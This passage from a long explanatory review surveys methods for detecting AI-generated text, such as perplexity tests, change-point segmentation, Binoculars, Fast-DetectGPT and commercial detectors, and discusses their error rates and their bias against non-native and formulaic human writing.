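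They also asked a person to edit 18 biographies of writers that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated. Each biography had 51 to 80 sentences, and the edits affected 10% to 29% of its sentences. Editing raised the Higher Criticism score of all 18 biographies, but a real user would not have the unedited version for comparison. The next table counts the biographies that the test flagged at the 5% level.

| Reference model | Edited, flagged | Unedited, flagged |
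|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Phi-2, a later model in the same series as Phi-1.5, found twice as many edited biographies. It gave three false positives where a 5% rate would produce about one, although 18 texts are too few to measure such a rate. The 5% level came from simulations with independent p-values, but sentences in a real article depend on one another. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the level from complete generated documents when enough are available.

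Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the document doesn't look like the unaltered output of that generator. Either a human editor or a less predictable chat model could cause this result. The list of suspected sentences can also include generated ones, because the method selects sentences from the pattern of all the p-values and doesn't require each one to be significant.

Higher Criticism works best when a few sentences deviate clearly. If an editor has changed most of a document slightly, Fisher's method may be better. It sums $-2\log p$ over all sentences, so many mildly small p-values can produce a significant total.

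A teacher usually asks the opposite question, whether a student's essay contains some generated sentences. The p-values would then have to measure how unusually predictable each sentence is for human writing. Kashtan and Kipnis expect many of their insights to apply to this reversed problem, but did not test this. The reversed problem is probably harder, because a human baseline has to cover students who write very differently, while sentences from one generator are easy to collect.

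### From sentences to passages

Generated sentences often come in blocks, and a method can use this to find them. Change-point detection compares the average scores on either side of a possible boundary. In the version by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, longer sentences can count for more because their scores are less noisy. If token noise is the only source of variation, the difference in standard errors is

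$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\ell}_1-\bar{\ell}_2|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}_1$ and $\bar{\ell}_2$ are the average log-perplexities on the two sides and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of tokens. With a token standard deviation of 2, a fall of 0.81 nats between two twenty-token sentences is 1.3 standard errors. The same fall between passages of 80 and 120 tokens is 2.8. The threshold must still be fairly high, because the program tries many possible boundaries.

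Li and colleagues tested this on documents in which models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 had rewritten one part. They used a trained detection score instead of perplexity. In stories with a single real boundary, labelling each sentence separately produced an average of 12.5 extra boundaries. Change-point detection produced an average of 1.0 extra without length weights and 2.6 with them. The weights clearly improved accuracy only when the pieces of text varied a lot in length.

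Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) show in *LA-CPD* how many of these extra boundaries wrongly flag human writing as generated. They trained a small model to score sentences and tested several methods on the same scores. On stories and news written entirely by people, labelling sentence by sentence was right for only 40% of sentences, while their own method was right for 91%. Their method compares up to six sentences on each side of a possible boundary and adds the boundary only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

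The advantage was smaller over the whole test set, which also contained documents partly written by GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, but a method that recovered almost none of the generated passages reached 71%. When Yang and colleagues gave their program the true number of boundaries, accuracy rose to 87%, so estimating that number is a large part of the problem.

A boundary can also fall mid-sentence, so Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, score single tokens and average each score with those of its neighbours, weighting the nearest most heavily. In their tests with a small Google model, single-token scores had a median AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61. Averaging over 15 tokens raised the median to between 0.70 and 0.93.

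A wider window reduces noise but also mixes human and generated tokens near a boundary. Lu and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared error of the smoothed score:

$$\Delta^2\pi^2 + \frac{2\kappa\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The first term depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the scores of human and generated text and on $\pi$, the share of the weight on tokens by the other author. In the second term, $\kappa$ is the sum of the correlations between tokens at different distances, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens after weighting. Their program widens the window around each token as long as the wider average agrees with the narrower ones, within the expected error.

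### Networks that label the whole document

The classifiers in the boundary study pick a single boundary in a ten-sentence passage, but a mixed document may switch between authors several times. A sequence labeller can mark each switch because it gives every word or sentence its own label, based on the scores around it.

*SeqXGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early method that labels each word and gives each sentence its most common label. The perplexity scores of single human and generated sentences overlapped heavily, so the method instead uses the log-probability of every word under four open models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA). A network finds local patterns in these four series of numbers, then combines information from the whole document to label the words. The mixed training documents always began with one to three human sentences followed by generated text, so they contained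 no switches back to a human author.

Later systems also model how labels follow one another. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) combines a transformer with a conditional random field (CRF), which learns how likely each label is to follow another and chooses the best overall sequence of labels. *SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses a CRF, along with a network that passes information between neighbouring and similar sentences.

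SenFlow's CRF learned to favour keeping the same label over switching by a factor of about 2.5. Labelling one sentence in the middle of a human passage as generated takes two switches, so the evidence from that sentence has to favour generation by a factor of more than about 6. A block of four generated sentences also takes two switches, but the evidence from the four sentences multiplies, so each needs to favour generation by a factor of only about 1.6. This suppresses isolated false flags but can miss a single generated sentence.

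Luo and colleagues tested SenFlow on 16,000 medical abstracts and news articles in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 had replaced about 30% of the sentences. They kept only documents whose overall perplexity stayed close to that of the original. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for human and generated sentences. The last two columns show scores when the generator or the subject was not in the detectors' training data.

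| Detector | Familiar texts | New generator | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.581 | – | – |
| SeqXGPT | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| SenFlow | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.811 |

These scores do not show that SenFlow detects predictability, because sentence length may explain part of the result, as in the boundary study. Replacement sentences from DeepSeek-V3.2 were about half as long as the surrounding human ones, and those from Kimi K2 were about a third shorter. DeepSeek's were easier to detect, although they slightly raised the documents' average perplexity. SenFlow also relies on a scoring model that its developers fine-tuned on samples from the target generators, which a teacher would not normally have.

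Real co-written documents can be much harder for trained detectors. Lu and colleagues tested detectors on 1,445 stories and essays by 63 volunteers who could accept, reject or edit suggestions from GPT-3. Two detectors the researchers had trained on mixed restaurant and business reviews had median AUROCs of 0.491 and 0.521, about the same as guessing. The smoothed token scores, which needed no labelled mixed documents, reached 0.765.

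## Predictable human writing, unpredictable generated writing, and relative scores

Combining sentence scores reduces random error, but a detector can still wrongly flag a student whose English is always simple and predictable. Perplexity can also miss generated text, because a chat model can produce text that GPT-2 predicts poorly. Several detectors therefore compare a text's perplexity with the value expected for that text.

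### Essays by non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, March 2023) tested seven popular detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers, and these essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the US ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

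Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity under the largest GPT-2 than the other TOEFL essays. To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. Perplexity rose, and the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the US essays, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The second result is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and flagging them was not clearly wrong. The first is more informative, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

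Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.035), and an author's country is a rough guide to their first language.

The eighth-graders were younger than most people who take the TOEFL and were doing a different task, so the two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, scored the same English essays with a small Llama model and then made a similar comparison in Czech. They ignored the first 50 tokens of every text, where perplexity is unreliable.

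| Writers | Average log-perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL essays | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| English: US eighth-graders | 2.99 | 0.44 |
| Czech: learners | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Czech: native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| Czech: proficient learners | 2.97 | 0.36 |
| Czech: native speakers aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 0.22 |

The English essays differ by 0.49 nats. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 5% of the US essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. That is a serious bias, but the seven detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays at a similar error rate on the US essays. Low perplexity under this model therefore probably explains only part of their result.

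In Czech the difference is reversed, and a threshold that flags 5% of the native schoolchildren's essays would flag only about 3% of the learners'. Al Ali and colleagues' explanation is that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, but grammar and spelling mistakes raise it, because the pieces of a misspelt word are improbable. Czech has complicated word endings, so learners make many such mistakes. The proficient learners scored lower than the other learners, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the older native speakers, although each of these two groups had only 29 essays. A perplexity detector may therefore be most unfair to people who have mastered a language's grammar but still write with a small vocabulary.

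Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme, a current commercial detector, on the English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the US ones. In 2023, the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so this is an improvement. But Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with log-perplexity (below 0.04), so something else about the essays must have caused these errors. A detector can therefore be unfair to English learners even if it doesn't rely on perplexity. On the Czech essays, Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' work and 1% of the native schoolchildren's.

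### Formulaic and memorized texts

Some kinds of writing are predictable whoever produces them. Al Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o write counterparts to texts from a Czech collection made up mostly of newspapers and magazines. The human texts had an average log-perplexity of 3.30 and GPT-4o's had 2.14, so a threshold of 2.72 lies midway between them. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, and human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40. By the bell-curve estimate, the threshold would flag about 85% of each group as generated.

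Abstracts probably score low because they follow a standard pattern. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text scores low because the reference model had seen this kind of text in training. A detector that they trained on word frequencies alone also had this problem, flagging 80% of the same thesis abstracts.

Memorized text is the extreme case of predictable human writing. A model can predict nearly every word of a famous passage that appeared many times in its training data. Suppose a 500-token essay has a log-perplexity of 3.3, except for a 100-token quotation from a well-known speech that scores 0.2. The quotation lowers the essay's average log-perplexity to 2.68 and its perplexity from 27 to 15. A teacher can avoid this by leaving quotations out of the average while keeping them in the prefix for the sentences that follow.

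### When generated text is hard to predict

Dubois and colleagues found that a high temperature can give generated text a high perplexity, and an unusual request can do the same. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer's log-perplexity was 2.20 under their reference model, well above the average for both human and generated text. Because the detector isn't given the request, the unlikely subject may make the answer look human-written. They call this the capybara problem.

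Detailed requests cause similar trouble in ordinary work. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports that GPTZero, which still used perplexity at the time, recognised only 24.3% of the research abstracts ChatGPT produced. Its success rate fell from 42.5% in the first of three tasks to 8.1% in the third, where ChatGPT polished existing abstracts. Much of the wording there may have come from the original authors.

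Rewriting by a person or a program also weakens the signal. After ChatGPT revised the style of its own college admission essays, their perplexity rose, and the highest detection rate among the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested fell from 100% to 13%. High perplexity therefore does not prove that a person wrote a text.

### Dividing by the expected surprise

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, measures how surprising a text is relative to how surprising it could be expected to be. It uses two related models with the same vocabulary. In the standard version, $P$ is the chat version of Falcon-7B, an open model, and $Q$ is the plain version. Both predict every token of the text from the tokens before it. The score is

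$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} Q_i(v)\log P_i(v)}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two models' predictions at position $i$. The numerator is the text's ordinary log-perplexity under $P$. The denominator is the log cross-perplexity, which is the average surprisal that $P$ would give to tokens drawn from $Q$ at the same positions. It is the cross-entropy from the earlier analysis, with a second model in place of the unknown author.

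The values in the next table are invented. Suppose one detector flags every text with a log-perplexity below 2.5, and Binoculars flags every text with a score below 0.901, the threshold Hans and colleagues use.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human essay | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Formulaic human report | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary generated essay | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
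| Generated answer to an odd request | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.81 |

Log-perplexity alone misclassifies the second and fourth texts, while the ratio classifies all four correctly. The capybara answer resembles the text in the last row. Its Binoculars score of 0.73 implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0, so the text was much less surprising than the models' uncertainty would suggest. The correction works only if the models are uncertain where the odd words occur. If both assign one word a high probability and the request forces another, the log-perplexity rises but the log cross-perplexity does not.

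On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It also correctly classified 99.67% of essays by English learners, and the same percentage after their grammar was corrected. Simple English is easier for both models to predict, so it lowers both the actual and the expected surprise. But these were not the TOEFL essays from Liang and colleagues' study, so the result can't be compared directly with that study's 61%.

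Memorized text remains a problem. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written. In a memorized passage, the actual word is nearly always the model's first choice, so its surprisal is lower than that of a word drawn at random from the model's predictions. Dividing by the expected surprisal can't remove that difference.

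The formula also implies that Binoculars can miss generated text. If a program drew every token from $Q$ without adjustment, the expected numerator would equal the denominator and the score would be about 1, which is roughly the human average. Binoculars therefore detects generated text only when the generator favours likely tokens more than $Q$ does, as chat training and low temperatures usually ensure. In languages that are rare in the training data of the two Falcon models, Binoculars seldom labelled human writing as generated but missed much of the generated text.

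### Comparing a text with altered copies

DetectGPT, the detector that introduced curvature, creates its own comparison texts. A second model replaces about 15% of the tokens to make around a hundred variants, and the reference model scores them all. The detector then computes

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $x$ is the text and $\tilde{x}$ is a variant. A generated text should be near a peak of the generator's probability, so most changes make it less probable. Changes to a human text can move the probability either way. Since a variant keeps the same topic and style, a strange subject lowers both terms and partly cancels out.

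*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*) replaces the rewritten variants with alternative tokens. At each position, the detector keeps the real prefix and compares the actual token with others that the model might have chosen there. If one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the result has a simple form:

$$d = \frac{\sum_i (H_i - s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}}$$

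Here $s_i$ is the surprisal of the actual token, $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction and $v_i$ is the variance of the log-probability at that position. Binoculars divides actual surprise by expected surprise, while this score takes the difference between them and adjusts for the variance. It needs only one run of the model because the text never changes. In its paper's speed test, Fast-DetectGPT took 4 minutes and DetectGPT took 22 hours.

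In the earlier example with "The city is", the entropy under the original reference model is 1.03 and the standard deviation of the log-probability is 0.36. Over twenty such positions, chat model A would score about 2.6 on average and the human writers about −1.1. Bao and colleagues found typical scores of around 3 for generated news articles and 0 for human ones. Text drawn directly from the model's own probabilities would also average 0, so this detector, like Binoculars, would miss it.

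The next table gives average AUROCs on news, stories and answers to biomedical questions, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model. The table also includes GPTZero for comparison.

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| DetectGPT | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.906 |
| GPTZero (2023) | 0.935 | 0.885 |

DetectGPT did worse than plain likelihood on both generators, although it did better in tests where the generator itself scored the text. This is probably because a peak in one model's probability may not be a peak in another's. Fast-DetectGPT improved on plain likelihood, especially for GPT-4. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. Bao and colleagues warn that it may still flag non-native writers too often, and suggest using reference models trained on more varied text.

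### Shuffling the text

*Luminol-AIDetect* compares the perplexity of each text with that of a shuffled copy. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence. Shuffling generally raises the perplexity of generated text more than that of human text. The program calculates five measures of the change, including the difference and the ratio between the two perplexities. It compares each measure with typical values for human and generated text in the same genre, then classifies the text by majority vote.

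Its developers tested it on RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eight genres and 11 generators.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Generated texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Compared with plain likelihood, all three relative scores missed fewer generated texts and wrongly flagged fewer human ones, with the larger improvement in wrongly flagged texts. Luminol-AIDetect had the lowest false positive rate, but it had the advantage of reference values for each genre, and it missed 15.3% of generated scientific abstracts. Deliberate alterations to generated texts raised its miss rate to 9.4% on average, compared with 22.0% for Binoculars and 32.7% for Fast-DetectGPT. On news in 18 languages, it missed 8.7% of generated texts, while Binoculars missed 82.3%. Very short texts remain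 difficult, and a user must know the genre to choose the right reference values.

### The same scores on newer generators

GPTZero's researchers retested two of these methods on much newer text (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *GPTZero*). They used 1,000 human and 1,000 generated texts in each of five genres. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast each wrote a quarter of the generated texts. The table shows AUROCs and the share of generated texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

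| Genre | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, caught | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.728 | 33.0% | 0.835 | 41.9% |
| Creative writing | 0.738 | 21.6% | 0.824 | 22.4% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.526 | 4.4% | 0.400 | 0.0% |
| Reviews of papers | 0.424 | 2.7% | 0.491 | 1.8% |
| Product reviews | 0.417 | 0.1% | 0.550 | 1.2% |

Both detectors can still distinguish human from generated essays and stories to some extent, but on the other three genres they perform close to chance or worse. Adam and colleagues attribute this to the age of the reference models, whose predictions no longer match what current chat models write. Binoculars usually ranked human abstracts as more machine-like than generated ones, so dividing by the expected surprise did not fix the problem with formulaic genres.

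GPTZero sells a competing product, and its researchers ran Binoculars with two Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon pair. Results also depend on the choice of prompts and human texts. In the 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, even plain likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.73 on GPT-5's scientific abstracts. The retest is still a strong reason not to rely on the error rates from RAID or from 2024. A school that used Binoculars at a false positive rate of 1% might miss more than half of the essays that current chatbots write.

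### A threshold for each type of assignment

HowkGPT uses ordinary perplexity but sets different thresholds for different categories of homework question. Vasilatos and colleagues used a dataset by Ibrahim and colleagues, which contains ten questions from each of 32 university courses, with three student answers and three ChatGPT answers per question. The professors classified each question by the kind of knowledge it required, such as facts or procedures, and by the mental task, such as remembering or evaluating. They also noted which answers needed code or mathematics. Vasilatos and colleagues report that separate thresholds for these categories were more accurate than a single one.

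In the Czech measurements, the threshold of 2.72 from newspapers and magazines would flag about 86% of human Wikipedia articles. A separate Wikipedia threshold of 2.04, midway between the human and generated averages, would flag about 12% of them and miss 3% of GPT-4o's articles.

This corrects for differences between assignments but not for differences between writers. A student who writes plainer English than their classmates will score low in every category. Small categories also make the thresholds uncertain. With 100 student answers in a category, a single unusual answer sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) also adapts thresholds to groups of texts.

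### From perplexity to trained networks

GPTZero, which made perplexity and burstiness famous, replaced both with a trained network in autumn 2023, according to its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, updated in July 2026. The September 2025 version of the page still said that the detector used them, so for about two years the company gave users an outdated explanation of their results.

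The new detector from Adam and colleagues is a network whose exact design is secret. They trained it on labelled human and generated documents from a database that includes 16 million news articles and 234,000 essays. In a single run, it classifies a document as human, AI or mixed and gives each sentence its own probability. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in older detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that a machine wrote half of the text or that the result was uncertain for all of it.

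In the test with the four new generators, GPTZero caught between 97.4% and 99.7% of the generated texts in each genre, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 93.5% of generated texts that rewriting tools had altered, while two competitors, Originality and Pangram, caught 57.3% and 49.7%. But the researchers acknowledge that results on familiar kinds of text are too optimistic. They also report that the network can do poorly on text from weaker models such as GPT-2, so it needs new training data as generators change.

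An independent audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), gives a somewhat different ranking. It tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa classifier from the GPT-2 era on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages generated by four 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across genres and generators.

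| Detector | Human passages flagged | Generated passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Originality | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 30.6–77.8% | 0.5–51.0% |

All three commercial detectors did well even on résumés, which are highly formulaic. They flagged almost none of the human-written ones, while RoBERTa flagged 69%. These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for every genre, using the same passages they tested. The best threshold for Originality ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés, so trained detectors can also need different thresholds for different genres. On passages of fewer than 50 words, only Pangram remained reliable.

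The audit covered news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, but no student essays. The figures also apply only to the versions tested. GPTZero complains that even academic papers treat detectors as if they never changed, and cites a study that did not name the version it used. A school that relies on a published error rate should check which version produced it, and test the current one on essays by its own students, including those still learning English.
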